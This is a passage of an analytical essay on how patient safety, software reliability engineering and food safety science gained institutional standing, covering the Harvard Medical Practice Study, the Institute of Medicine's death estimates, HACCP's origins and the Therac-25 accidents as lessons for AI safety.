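# How patient safety, software reliability engineering and food safety gained institutional standing, and what this suggests for AI safety

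## What institutional standing is, and the three fields in outline

Patient safety, software reliability engineering and food safety science grew out of practical worries that hospitals injure some of their patients, that programs fail while people depend on them, and that food sometimes makes people ill. Over the twentieth century, doctors, engineers and microbiologists tried to turn these worries into recognised disciplines, with journals, trained specialists and a place in regulation. AI safety researchers, who study how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, are now attempting something similar, and the three older fields are examples of how such an attempt can go.

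The three fields gained institutional standing in very different ways. All of them have experts, and all have conferences or journals. US food law also defines a trained role, the "preventive controls qualified individual", in eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice, Hazard Analysis, and Risk-Based Preventive Controls* (2015). Unless an exemption applies, a food factory needs such a person to develop and carry out its safety plan, as Penn State Extension's *What is a Preventive Controls Qualified Individual* explains. Hospitals employ patient safety officers, and Pennsylvania has required its hospitals to designate one since the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Medical Care Availability and Reduction of Error (MCARE) Act* (2002).

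Software reliability engineering has nothing comparable. It has had an international symposium since 1990, a standard handbook since 1996 and a formula for the quantity it studies, yet most software is released without anyone having estimated how often it will fail. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (Cusick, 2019) calls the field "always a niche practice" within software engineering. That judgement is more credible because Cusick has used these methods on and off since 1992 and plainly admires them. He cites a 1998 review by Bill Everett and two co-authors, which found that few organisations even measured reliability. He also describes the field's use as widespread, and lists AT&T, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and NASA's Space Shuttle programme among its users. Both descriptions can be true, because a field can have many large users and still cover only a small share of all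 software.

The puzzle, then, is that the field with the most exact measure has the least hold on the people outside it.

### Five terms that are easy to run together

A *discipline* is a body of knowledge and methods, together with the people who develop and teach it. Software reliability engineering clearly meets this definition.

A *profession* is an occupation that applies expert knowledge to particular cases and has a say in who may join, as medicine and law do. Sociologists long tried to define the word with lists of traits (formal training, entry by examination, a code of ethics), but it was easy to choose traits that gave the answer one wanted. The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *The System of Professions* (1988), recalls the complaint that anybody who disliked social work could find a trait that excluded social workers. Asking whether patient safety is "really" a profession is probably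 a waste of effort, especially since most people who practise it already belong to another profession.

A *credential* marks a person as qualified. It can be a licence, a required course or a voluntary certificate. The professions have traditionally sought exclusive control over licensing, certification and the accreditation of training programmes, according to *Professional Licensure Organizational Behavior and the Public Interest*.

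A *regulatory hook* is a clause in a law, standard, accreditation rule or payment rule that obliges someone to use a discipline's method or its qualified people. A hook can exist without a credential, as in Pennsylvania's act. The act gives the patient safety officer duties such as ensuring that every reported serious event is investigated, but it defines the officer as whomever the facility designates. The clause on the post requires no degree, course or examination. The federal food rule is an intermediate case. It recognises a standard course but accepts job experience instead, and Penn State Extension tells companies that nobody needs a certificate to serve.

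A discipline has *institutional standing* when people outside it must, or routinely do, use its methods and defer to its experts. Hooks usually create the obligation. Voluntary use and deference depend on persuasion, which can be slow and rather accidental. John Musa, the Bell Labs engineer who did most to spread software reliability engineering, told Cusick how AT&T came to promote it across the company. An AT&T vice president visiting Hewlett-Packard saw signs all over the building for a talk by Musa of AT&T, whom he had never met, and began to wonder what his own firm was missing.

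A field does not always have both journals and legal requirements for its work. Software reliability engineering has a large literature, but no general law requires makers of ordinary software to estimate a failure rate. Milk inspection had legal requirements before it had a journal. The International Association for Food Protection's *History* records that 35 men from Australia, Canada and the United States held the first meeting of the International Association of Dairy and Milk Inspectors in Milwaukee in October 1911. Cities and states already had milk rules for inspectors to enforce by then, but for the next quarter of a century the association published only the proceedings of its annual meetings. Its first journal, the *Journal of Milk Technology*, appeared in October 1937, according to its present-day magazine, *Food Protection Trends* (2011).

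### What each field studies and who practises it

Patient safety concerns adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness. Emanuel and colleagues (2008), in *Advances in Patient Safety*, define it as a health care discipline that applies safety science methods to achieve a trustworthy system of care. They also define it as an attribute of health care systems that keeps adverse events few and mild and helps patients recover from those that happen. The distinction matters because a hospital can acquire the discipline (an officer, a committee, a reporting form) and still injure as many patients as before.

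Patient safety formed as a field in the 1990s around a new view of error. Doctors had assumed that well-trained, conscientious practitioners do not make mistakes, so they treated a mistake as evidence of incompetence that deserved punishment. People therefore hid their mistakes, and hospitals learned little from them. The newer view drew on the psychologist James Reason, who traced errors at the bedside to earlier "latent" errors, which are defects in equipment, staffing, training or management that make mistakes more likely. If that is right, punishing the person who made the mistake leaves its cause in place, while a redesign may remove it. Emanuel and colleagues give the example of gas connectors with incompatible shapes, which make it impossible to attach an anaesthetic gas to the oxygen port. They describe the first conference on the subject, at the Annenberg Center for Health Sciences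 in 1996, as a natural next step after the surgeon Lucian Leape's 1994 work on error in medicine.

It is harder to say who practises patient safety. By 2008 there were full-time safety officers, and universities were introducing master's degrees. Pennsylvania had required hospitals to have a patient safety officer since 2002. But Emanuel and colleagues also count everyone in health care as a practitioner, and they expect safety to remain a secondary identity for most people, so that a cardiologist is still primarily a cardiologist. Their article is partly advocacy. They call on organisations to adopt their definition because, they argue, the major consensus statements had never fully defined the field.

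Food safety science is much older. It studies hazards, which the federal rule defines as biological, chemical or physical agents that could cause illness or injury, and how to keep them out of food or reduce them to an acceptable level. It grew out of microbiology and public health, with milk as an early concern. Its best-known method, HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points), developed in the 1960s through work on food for American astronauts. HACCP makes food safe by controlling steps in its production instead of testing the finished product. The field's practitioners are government inspectors, university microbiologists and the quality staff of food companies.

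Software reliability engineering studies one number, the probability that a program runs without failure for a stated time under stated conditions of use. In the simplest case, where failures arrive at a constant rate, the formula is

R(τ) = exp(−λτ)

where τ is the running time and λ the failure intensity, or failures per unit of running time. A program that fails on average once in 100 hours has λ = 0.01. Its chance of getting through a 10-hour run is exp(−0.1), about 90%, and its chance of getting through 100 hours is only about 37%. The conditions of use matter as much as the arithmetic, since the same program can be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another who lean on different features. Engineers therefore draw up an "operational profile", a table of how often users call on each function, and test in those proportions.

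Software reliability engineering dates from the late 1960s, when the first statistical model appeared and a 1968 NATO conference devoted a session to reliability. Much of the early work was done at Bell Labs and on military and space projects. Practitioners have mostly been engineers at telephone, defence, aerospace and computer companies, along with academics who build the models.

Only this last field is a branch of engineering by descent, since its founders adapted methods for predicting the failure of hardware. Patient safety arose in medicine and food safety in microbiology and public health, and the word "engineering" fits them only because both borrowed engineering methods. One of the loans was even the same. Failure modes and effects analysis, in which designers list the ways each part of a system could fail and what would follow, lies behind HACCP, and Emanuel and colleagues name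 it as one of the two techniques most closely associated with patient safety. (The other is root cause analysis, the search for underlying causes after an adverse event.)

### Two tools from sociology

In *The Professionalization of Everyone?*, the sociologist Harold Wilensky (1964) examined the histories of eighteen occupations and found a typical order of events by which occupations become professions. First, people begin to do the work full time. A training school opens, and universities later take over the training. Practitioners then form an association, campaign for a law that protects their title or their work, and finally adopt a formal code of ethics.

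This list is useful for checking which steps a field has taken, but it is a poor guide to the order in which to take them. The order describes how the established professions developed, and Wilensky found that newer and marginal occupations departed from it, which he attributed to struggles over power and status. He expected very few occupations ever to reach the authority of medicine or law. The fields here depart from the order too. Patient safety gained a post established in law in 2002, while its degrees were still new in 2008. Software reliability engineering took its early steps in a reasonable order, with Bell Labs courses in 1988 and a symposium in 1990, but no licensing law for its practitioners followed.

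Readers mostly passed over another of Wilensky's ideas, which he thought better than the sequence. Looking back in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1980), he wrote that the ideal base for professional authority is knowledge "neither too general and vague" nor "too narrow and specific". When it is too general, laymen feel they have it already, and when it is too narrow, somebody can reduce it to a routine. Patient safety risks being too general, because its own theorists count all hospital staff as practitioners. Software reliability seems to risk being too narrow, because from 1983 engineers could get the main models in a ready-made program, SMERFS, from a US Navy laboratory. Food safety may be better placed, because a hazard analysis requires both general microbiology and close knowledge of a particular product and plant. This is a conjecture from three cases, none of which Wilensky studied.

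Abbott argued that associations, licences and ethics codes succeed or fail because of competition over *jurisdiction*, an occupation's accepted claim to be the one that handles a kind of problem. He thought sociologists had wrongly focused on these outward forms of professional life, because a history of the forms cannot explain their success or failure. Beauticians have licences and estate agents have ethics codes, as he points out in a passage quoted in *The professions as an object of study* (2008). An occupation can gain jurisdiction when a new kind of problem arises, or when the occupation that handled an old one gives it up or loses control of it. The winner may get full control, or control subordinate to another group.

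Patient safety fits Abbott's model fairly well. Doctors had treated error as their own affair, and after an injury the hospital's lawyers and risk managers took over and advised everyone to admit nothing. Evidence that injuries were common and mostly preventable weakened that arrangement, and safety specialists took on some of the work of handling error. They investigate and recommend, while clinicians continue to treat patients. The model allows for such a subordinate settlement, but Abbott built it on occupations that wanted work for themselves, and patient safety's advocates want everyone to do safety work.

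In food safety, the inspectors' association claimed a wider field each time it changed its name. The name referred to "dairy and milk inspectors" in 1911, "milk sanitarians" twenty-five years later, and "milk and food sanitarians" in 1947. The association added "environmental" in 1966 and adopted "food protection" in 1999.

Software reliability engineers had to start at an earlier stage, because the people who already had jurisdiction denied that there was a problem. Norman Schneidewind, who began building models for the US Navy in 1971, told Cusick that contractors used to say "our software does not fail". Some engineers argued that the concept of reliability did not apply to software, because it does not wear out. In the 1990s, Everett and his co-authors still encountered the belief that software cannot break, although researchers had by then published more than a hundred models of software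 failure.

| Period | Food safety science | Software reliability engineering | Patient safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1960 | 1911: milk inspectors' association; 1937: first journal | | |
| 1960s and 1970s | 1960s: HACCP takes shape | 1967: first model; 1968: NATO conference; 1975: Musa's paper on running time | |
| 1980s | | 1987: Musa's textbook; 1988: Bell Labs courses | Anaesthetists apply methods from aviation and engineering |
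| 1990s | 1999: association takes the name "food protection" | 1990: symposium; 1993: guide to recommended models; 1996: handbook | 1994: Leape on error in medicine; 1996: Annenberg conference |
| 2000s | | 2007: draft of a new recommended practice | 2002: Pennsylvania requires safety officers; 2008: Emanuel and colleagues' definition |
| 2010s | 2015: federal rule defines the qualified individual | 2019: Cusick's "niche" verdict | |

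## Counting the harm and getting it accepted as a problem

Before a discipline can claim a kind of harm as its own, its members have to persuade outsiders that the harm is common, that much of it is preventable, and that preventing it is somebody's job. American patient safety advocates did this mostly with a count of injured patients. In food safety, outsiders were convinced by outbreaks. Software reliability engineers never convinced outsiders of all three points for software in general.

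### The Harvard Medical Practice Study

In the 1980s American doctors, lawyers and legislators were arguing over malpractice suits with little evidence about how often medical care injured patients. *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients* (Brennan, Leape and colleagues, 1991), the first report of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, provided some. It used 30,121 records from a sample of patients discharged from 51 New York hospitals in 1984. Nurses and medical-records analysts screened the records and passed about a quarter of them to doctors. Two doctors independently read each of those records and scored how confident they were that treatment, rather than the illness, had injured the patient. An injury counted as an adverse event if the average score was at least 4 out of 6 and the injury had prolonged the hospital stay or left the patient disabled at discharge.

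The reviewers found adverse events in 3.7% of admissions. Most of these patients recovered within a month, but 13.6% of the adverse events led to death. The reviewers attributed 27.6% of the adverse events to negligence, meaning care below the standard expected of doctors in the community. For the whole state, the sample implied 98,609 adverse events in 1984, which at least contributed to 13,451 deaths.

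The weak point was the doctors' agreement with one another. At two hospitals a second team reviewed the same 318 records as the first. One team found adverse events in 48 records and the other in 56, with 35 in common, which is fairly good. For negligence the teams found 13 and 16 cases and had only 4 in common. The usual statistic for such comparisons is kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where p₀ is the share of records on which the reviewers agreed and pₑ the share on which they would have agreed by chance. The teams gave the same verdict on negligence in 93% of records, which sounds excellent, but two teams that each picked 4 or 5% of the records at random would have matched in about 91%. Kappa was therefore only 0.24 for negligence, against 0.61 for adverse events. Brennan and colleagues were open about this. They pointed out that the two teams' totals were similar, so the overall rates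 could be about right even if many of the individual verdicts were wrong.

### Why little changed before 1999

In the 1990s, people read the study largely for its bearing on lawsuits. It had begun as research on malpractice, and its concepts of adverse event and negligence came from liability law. Richard Anderson, chairman of a malpractice insurer, attacked it in *An “Epidemic” of Medical Malpractice?*, and according to the introduction to his critique, the study had figured prominently in congressional hearings. Readers concerned with liability wanted to know how many doctors were negligent and who should pay, which has little to do with redesigning a hospital.

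Lucian Leape, one of the study's authors, tried to redirect the discussion with his 1994 article on error. In *The Moment of Patient Safety*, the historian Christopher Sirrs (2024) quotes the article's best-known line, which compared deaths from medical harm to "three jumbo-jet crashes every 2 days". The comparison suggests why hospitals had not received the attention that airlines get. A crash kills hundreds at once, while hospital deaths happen one at a time, among people already ill.

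The public knew that medical mistakes happened. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err is Human* (2000) reports a 1997 poll of Americans by Louis Harris & Associates for the new National Patient Safety Foundation. More than four in five respondents had heard of a case in which someone made a medical mistake. 42% had learned of the most recent case from a friend or relative, and 39% from the news media. Yet respondents rated health care 4.9 out of 7 for safety, and thought it much safer than food handling. 75% said that keeping professionals with bad track records from providing care would be a very effective remedy. So they accepted that the harm existed, and held individual doctors and nurses responsible. People with that view have no obvious reason to want a new discipline, since licensing boards and courts already deal with bad doctors.

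### How the Institute of Medicine arrived at 98,000 deaths

In November 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, published *To Err is Human*. The report estimated, without doing a new count, that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 hospital patients a year in the United States. The upper figure came from the New York records, by then fifteen years old, and the lower one from a similar study of 1992 records in Colorado and Utah. The chapter on the estimate gives the inputs but leaves out the calculation, which is a simple multiplication.

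| Step | New York inputs | Colorado and Utah inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US hospital admissions in 1997 | 33.6 million | 33.6 million |
| Share with an adverse event | 3.7%, or 1,243,000 | 2.9%, or 974,000 |
| Share of those that were fatal | 13.6%, or 169,000 | 6.6%, or 64,300 |
| Share of those that were preventable | 58%, or 98,000 | 53%, or 34,100 |
| Figure the Institute published | 98,000 | 44,000 |

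The New York column almost exactly matches the published figure. The other column falls 10,000 short, and 68% of the fatal events would have to be preventable to close the gap. Perhaps the Institute used a separate, higher preventable share for deaths. That would be reasonable, since the New York reviewers found negligence in 51% of fatal adverse events, well above the share for all adverse events. But then the two ends of the range would rest on different methods. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the share of adverse events that were fatal, which was twice as high in New York.

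The sum also relies on an uncertain figure for the preventable share. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review from 2000, accepted the adverse event rates but pointed out that the original studies had not defined a preventable adverse event, and that nobody had formally tested how reliable judgements about preventability were. It called the methods behind the upper figure "highly subjective".

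The Institute compared its lower estimate of deaths with the 43,458 Americans who died in motor vehicle accidents. Brennan and colleagues had warned in 1991 that the deaths in their study were not directly comparable, in economic terms, with those in car accidents, whose victims were generally younger and healthier. Many of the patients in the study were already gravely ill, and the study's doctors had not tried to judge how much life each one lost. The paper's example was a comatose patient with advanced lung cancer, on a ventilator, whose lung collapsed after a doctor inserted a catheter. The patient might otherwise have lived for hours or days, but the death counted the same as any other.

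None of this stopped the estimate from getting medical harm accepted as a problem. The 1991 article, published in a medical journal, had given percentages for one state alongside findings on negligence. In 1999 a national body estimated the number of deaths, ranked medical error among the leading causes of death, and attributed the deaths to badly designed systems. Leape (2001), in *How Many Medical Error Deaths Are There Really?*, complained that the shocking figures "drowned out the primary message" about systems. He was probably right, though it seems unlikely that the message would have spread as far without them.

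### Hayward and Hofer's objection

In July 2001 the physicians Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer directly challenged the IOM report's estimates of medical errors. Their reviewers examined 111 deaths at seven hospitals for American veterans. The initial results resembled earlier findings. California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors* reported that the reviewers thought optimal care might have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, and rated 6% as probably or definitely preventable. But doctors who reviewed the same death often disagreed. After allowing for this and for how ill the patients were, Hayward and Hofer estimated that only 0.5% would have lived another three months in good condition with optimal care.

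Disagreement matters here because preventable deaths are a small minority. Suppose that 3 deaths in 100 are truly preventable and that a reviewer misjudges 5% of cases in either direction. The reviewer will catch nearly all of the 3, but will also wrongly add about 5 of the other 97, and report almost 8. A second reviewer with the same error rate will report almost 8 as well. The numbers are invented, but they show that two teams can arrive at similar totals and both be far too high, which weakens the reassurance that Brennan and colleagues drew from their own repeat review. (The Harvard study averaged two doctors' scores, so it had some protection against this.)

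Leape, who had also sat on the Institute's committee, answered within weeks. He thought it ethically indefensible to suggest that an error counts for less because the patient was dying anyway. He also thought the patient's prognosis was irrelevant, because people investigate accidents to protect future patients. He criticized the study's method on the grounds that elderly veterans from seven hospitals do not represent the nation, that only 29 of the patients had more than the two reviews used in the Harvard study, and that the 0.5% rested on the roughly seven deaths that made up the 6%. He added that the 6% was close to the 8% that the Harvard researchers had found, so the newspapers could have reported the study as a confirmation.

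Leape's comparison of 6% with 8% is fair, but it doesn't answer Hayward and Hofer's main point, because both percentages depend on the kind of judgement they were questioning. Their statistical argument was stronger, and later work has moved towards their view. *Rate of preventable mortality in hospitalized patients* (Rodwin, Bilan and Merchant, 2020) pooled eight studies with 12,503 hospital deaths and estimated that 3.1% were preventable. It suggested that there were about 22,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, about 7,150 of them among patients who could have expected to live more than three months.

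By then the dispute over the estimate hardly mattered to the standing of patient safety. Even in 2001 Hayward told the newsletter *Patient Safety Alert* that his study supported "the notion that there is a big problem". An estimate can apparently be several times too high and still help get a problem accepted, as long as the corrected figure is also alarming. People have continued to reach for large numbers since the dispute, however. *Estimating deaths due to medical error* (Shojania and Dixon-Woods, 2017) contested a newer claim that medical error was the third leading cause of death in the United States. The claim's proponents had simply combined rates from earlier studies.

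### Britain, where the count came last

The British case suggests that a known harm can become a recognised problem before its rate is well known. Sirrs writes that the rate of adverse events in British hospitals was largely unknown until about 2000, when patient safety was already becoming government policy.

Doctors had long known that treatment could injure patients. In the nineteenth century the surgeon James Simpson said that a hospital patient was more likely to die than an English soldier at Waterloo. But the profession had regulated itself since 1858, and only doctors could judge whether care was safe. In 1979 the General Medical Council, which could strike doctors off the register, told them that it was not concerned with errors of diagnosis or treatment, and that disparaging a colleague's skill might be serious misconduct. In 1985 government health officials argued that statistics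 on clinical error would be hard to collect and of "doubtful value".

The first pressure on hospital managers to prevent error was financial. Negligence claims in the Oxford region rose fivefold over the 1980s, and the insurance-like subscriptions that doctors paid to cover such claims rose by 2,700% in the ten years to 1988. In January 1990 the government moved the cost of claims against hospital doctors to the hospitals. Managers who had been able to leave error to the doctors now had a financial reason to prevent it, and over the next few years hospitals hired risk managers and set up systems for reporting incidents. Sirrs sees these changes as the managerial foundation of patient safety. Hospitals mainly wanted to save money, but a reporting system set up to forecast lawsuits can also help prevent injuries.

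Scandals then made self-regulation hard to defend. The most damaging involved heart surgery on children at Bristol Royal Infirmary, where death rates were higher than at other specialist units and an anaesthetist had to blow the whistle. In February 1998 the families laid fifty small black coffins outside the General Medical Council. In 2000 the Department of Health's report *An Organisation with a Memory* estimated that one in ten hospital patients, or more than 850,000 a year, suffered an adverse event. By then the government had already decided that doctors could not be left to deal with the problem alone.

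Sirrs concludes that patient safety was a cultural development as well as an intellectual one, and that the decline of doctors' autonomy made it possible. The British case thus fits Abbott's account of jurisdiction too. Sirrs is less convincing when he takes the near-simultaneous rise of patient safety in Britain and America as a sign of similar cultural changes in both, because imitation would produce the same timing. James Reason, who was British, attended the American reformers' 1996 Annenberg conference and then sat on the committee that wrote the British report. Cultural change and imitation probably both contributed. The lawsuits and scandals created demand for change, and Reason and others already had a theory.

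### Two outbreaks

Food safety specialists also had a method before there was much demand for it. In April 1971 the food company Pillsbury presented HACCP at a national conference in Denver, but the industry did not rush to adopt it. That summer, canned potato soup from a firm called Bon Vivant caused botulism, a paralysing and often fatal form of poisoning. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* reports two deaths, but there was probably only one. Histories of the case usually describe a New York couple who shared a can, and say that the husband died and the wife survived.

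The death led investigators to the factory. According to Food Safety News' *HACCP*, they found undercooked soup, poor records and a can-sealing fault dating back to 1959, and the Food and Drug Administration had to admit that its inspectors had not visited in four years. Botulism then turned up at Campbell's, a far bigger company, and in another firm's green beans. The canners' own trade association petitioned for federal rules.

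Much the same happened with meat in 1993, when hamburgers from the restaurant chain Jack in the Box made nearly 700 people ill with a dangerous strain of *E. coli* and killed four children. The meat had passed federal inspection, but inspectors relied on sight, touch and smell, which cannot detect bacteria. According to NASA, the meat and poultry industries lobbied for regulation to win back their customers. The government made HACCP compulsory for them in 1996.

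These numbers are tiny next to the Institute of Medicine's estimates, but industry and government responded to them faster. Investigators of an outbreak can answer most of the questions that the Harvard reviewers struggled with. Laboratories can find the same toxin or strain in the patient and in the food, so nobody has to rate on a scale of 0 to 6 how likely it is that the food caused the illness. The product has a maker, and investigators can usually see what went wrong in the maker's process. An outbreak also hurts companies that did nothing wrong, because frightened customers stop buying canned soup or hamburgers from anyone, and this gives the whole industry a reason to ask for rules. Hospitals face less of this pressure, because patients who read about a death at one hospital can rarely avoid all hospitals.

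An outbreak shows that something can go badly wrong but gives little indication of how often it does. Attention therefore tends to stay on the food that caused the last outbreak. For about twenty years after 1973, low-acid canned foods were the only foods under HACCP rules, although the method could have been applied to others.

### Software failures that nobody counted

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the amount of use. Software companies seldom had both figures, and had little reason to publish what they had. Failures happened on customers' premises, and the customer often restarted the machine and carried on. When complaints did reach the developer, there was no record of how long the program had run for users who had no complaint. Medicine has the same difficulty with voluntary reports. The Institute of Medicine cites 324 Australian family doctors who reported 805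 incidents between 1993 and 1995, and notes that such reports cannot give a rate because nobody knows how many patients were at risk. The Harvard team could calculate a rate because every hospital stay leaves a record, whether or not anything goes wrong, but ordinary software left no comparable records for researchers to sample.

The earliest failure data that Cusick describes came from 20 projects at one company, Bell Laboratories, where John Musa collected it in the early 1970s. Martin Shooman, who built some of the first reliability models, wanted a database for the whole industry, but it never really appeared. Contractors told Norman Schneidewind that their software did not fail, and without such a database only their customers could contradict them.

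People did not even agree on what to count as a failure, and many developers left that decision to the customer. Glenford Myers's 1976 book on software reliability describes a missile warning system that reported the rising moon as an incoming rocket. One can call this a failure of the program, or say that the program met its specification and that the people who wrote the specification forgot the moon. Users had also learned to tolerate unreliable systems. A speaker at the 1968 NATO conference remarked that people were fairly comfortable with such a system as long as it recovered quickly.

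Engineers did count defects. In the 1990s many developers considered one defect per thousand lines of code relatively good, and at that rate a million-line program would reach its users with about a thousand defects. But the count didn't measure injuries, and most of those defects might never trouble anyone, so the figure gave outsiders little reason for alarm.

The Therac-25 accidents should have done for software safety what the Bon Vivant botulism case did for food safety. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, gave massive overdoses to six known patients in the United States and Canada, at least three of whom died. Earlier models had hardware interlocks, devices that physically prevent the beam from firing when the settings are wrong. The designers left some of these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software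 instead. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Texas, the operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry to electrons within a few seconds. The screen showed the correction, but the program did not register it while setting up the machine, and the patient received many times the prescribed dose. After the first of these two accidents, the manufacturer told the hospital's staff that an overdose was impossible and that it knew of no others, although there had been earlier cases elsewhere.

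The accidents had identifiable victims, a named manufacturer and a fault that investigators could reproduce. Yet they did not help reliability modelling, partly because the software was fairly reliable by the modellers' definition. Nancy Leveson, the computer scientist who investigated the accidents with Clark Turner, pointed out that it had worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and that the manufacturer had mistaken this reliability for safety. Taking 30,000 treatments as a round number, six failures give a reliability of 99.98% per treatment, so a model that counts every failure equally would have rated the machine highly.

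The manufacturer had also discredited failure estimates by making them up. Its safety analysis put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in a hundred billion, with no supporting evidence. Leveson and others urged hardware interlocks, simpler design, proper documentation and independent code review, all of which a regulator can ask for without anyone estimating a failure rate.

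## Finding a method that prevents harm: food plants, operating rooms and intensive care

Once people accept that a harm is common and preventable, a new discipline needs a method that ordinary staff can learn and that prevents harm visibly enough to convince outsiders. Food safety specialists had one by the end of the 1960s. Anaesthetists found theirs in the 1980s and intensive care doctors in the 2000s, though the evidence for these two methods was weaker than their admirers tend to assume.

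### Why testing finished food fails

The obvious way to keep dangerous food from customers is to test it before it leaves the factory. But contamination is usually rare, and a test finds it only if somebody happens to pick a bad package. If a share p of the packages is contaminated, a tester who opens n of them at random will find at least one bad one with probability

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose 1 package in 1,000 is contaminated. If a factory tests 60 packages, its chance of finding a contaminated one is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%, so it will ship the batch about 94 times in 100. To raise the chance to 95%, it has to test about 3,000 packages, or about 30,000 if only 1 in 10,000 is contaminated. Opening a package generally ruins it, so testing this many might destroy the whole batch.

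A clean result is also weak evidence that a batch is safe. Even if 5% of the batch were contaminated, the tester would draw 60 clean packages about one time in twenty. And the formula overstates how well testing works, because it assumes that the laboratory never misses a contaminated sample.

The scientists who prepared food for American astronauts ran into this problem early. Paul Lachance, who led NASA's side of the work, set strict limits on bacteria. Dowdy lists the 1971 limits for prototype space foods in *From Mercury to the ISS*, which included no salmonella in a 10-gram sample. For the Gemini flights of the mid-1960s, Lachance's team tested the finished food and, according to NASA, destroyed batch after batch when they found irregularities. Stier and Sperber (2009) write in *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* that manufacturers had to test so much of the food that little was left to use.

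### How Pillsbury, NASA and the Army built HACCP

Pillsbury joined the space programme as a contractor in 1959 to make food cubes that would not crumble in a weightless cabin. Its lead scientist, the microbiologist Howard Bauman, worked with Lachance and with food scientists at the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts.

They took their solution from weapons and spacecraft engineering. The Army laboratories already used failure modes and effects analysis to study the reliability of weapons, and munitions makers had apparently controlled critical points in production to make sure shells went off. From 1963, NASA's Apollo office issued guidelines instructing contractors to identify and control every point at which a critical system might fail. The office wrote them with hardware in mind, but it also considered food critical to the mission, so Lachance and Bauman had to apply the same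 analysis to astronauts' food.

They reduced it to three instructions: look for the places in production where a hazard could enter, work out how to prevent, control or remove the hazard at each one, and take frequent measurements there. NASA also made the team keep meticulous records. Stier and Sperber, who celebrated the method's birthday in 2009, counted from the year Pillsbury signed its contract. That is a little early, since most of the method seems to date from the Apollo work after 1963.

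HACCP reached ordinary food after glass turned up in Pillsbury's farina, a wheat cereal that many parents fed to infants, and Bauman persuaded the company to use the new system for its own products. After the botulism cases of 1971, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. The course, in September 1972, consisted of 11 days of lectures and discussion and 10 days of evaluating canning plants. Experienced inspectors could apparently learn the method in those three weeks without becoming microbiologists.

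Pillsbury soon added two principles, on critical limits and corrective actions, to the original three. In 1992 reports, an American advisory committee and Codex, the international body for food standards, added two more, on verification and records.

### The seven principles in a soup cannery

FSIS's *HACCP Principles* (2021), training material for US Department of Agriculture inspectors, lists the seven principles in the order below. The right-hand column applies them to canned soup, the kind of low-acid food that caused the Bon Vivant case.

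| Principle | In a soup cannery |
|---|---|
| 1. Conduct a hazard analysis | Spores of *Clostridium botulinum*, the bacterium behind botulism, survive boiling. In a sealed can, with no oxygen and little acid, they can grow and produce toxin. |
| 2. Determine critical control points | The retort, a large pressure cooker, has to kill the spores. The sealing machine has to close the can, because a leak lets bacteria in after cooking. |
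| 3. Establish critical limits | The coldest part of every can must receive heat equivalent to at least 2.5 minutes at 121°C. Specialists turn this into a cooking time and retort temperature for each recipe and can size. |
| 4. Establish monitoring procedures | The operator checks the thermometer and clock for each batch, and an instrument records the temperature throughout. Another worker regularly takes cans apart to measure the seal. |
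| 5. Establish corrective actions | If the temperature drops too low, the operator cooks the batch for longer or sets it aside until a specialist has judged whether it is safe. |
| 6. Establish records | The operator signs the temperature chart and notes which batch it belongs to. |
| 7. Establish verification | A supervisor reads the charts before the soup leaves, and technicians check the thermometer against a more accurate one. |

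The critical limit is the part that requires microbiology. At a constant temperature, heat kills a constant proportion of the surviving spores in each minute. If D is the time it takes to kill nine spores in ten, and N₀ is the number at the start, the number left after t minutes is

N = N₀ × 10^(−t/D)

For *C. botulinum*, the usual value of D at 121°C is about 0.21 minutes. Canners aim for twelve tenfold reductions, which take about 2.5 minutes (12 × 0.21) and cut the number of spores by a factor of 10^12. If a billion cans each held a thousand spores, far more than one would expect in real soup, on average one spore would survive across all the cans. The figure is an extrapolation from experiments with far fewer spores, so it is better to treat it as a very large safety margin than as a precise rate.

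Testing finished cans could not practically give the same assurance. By the formula for finished packages, a 95% chance of finding a bad can when one in a billion is bad takes about three billion tests. The cannery doesn't need these tests because scientists have measured how heat kills the spores, and the operator measures the heat every time.

Small errors in that measurement matter a lot because D grows roughly tenfold for every 10°C drop in temperature. In boiling water at 100°C, the same treatment would take more than five hours. If a thermometer reads 2°C too high, the soup cooks at 119°C, and 2.5 minutes gives between seven and eight tenfold reductions instead of twelve. The cannery would still kill nearly all the spores but would lose most of its safety margin without anyone noticing. The seventh principle therefore includes checking the thermometer.

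Bacteriologists had already measured the heat resistance of these spores by the 1920s. HACCP added a way to make sure that every batch got the treatment. The plan in the table has a check for each fault that investigators found at Bon Vivant.

The method also divides the work sensibly. The retort operator has to know the limit, read a thermometer and be allowed to hold back a batch. Specialists do the harder job of writing the plan beforehand, and they have to do it again for each product, because a thick soup heats more slowly than a broth. General Mills makes Honey Nut Cheerios at three plants in North America, and each has its own plan, according to NASA. HACCP comes close to Wilensky's middle ground between vague knowledge and mere routine, because the daily checks are routine but writing the plan is not.

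HACCP works best when some step in production reliably kills the bacteria. Stier and Sperber point out that a dairy can pasteurise milk, but farmers have no comparable treatment for fresh produce, nor do meat packers for raw meat. For these foods, a HACCP plan can reduce contamination but not eliminate it. The hamburgers that made people ill in 1993 were therefore a harder problem for HACCP than canned soup, because *E. coli* in hamburgers is killed on the restaurant's grill. Stier and Sperber also attribute most failures in plants with HACCP to poor cleaning and sanitation, which a HACCP plan assumes are adequate.

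### Near misses in the operating room

Anaesthetists were probably the first doctors to draw on safety research from outside medicine, according to *The impact of “To Err Is Human” on patient safety in anesthesiology*. They had good reason to, because a patient under general anaesthesia often cannot breathe unaided and can suffer brain damage within minutes if the hose from the breathing machine comes loose.

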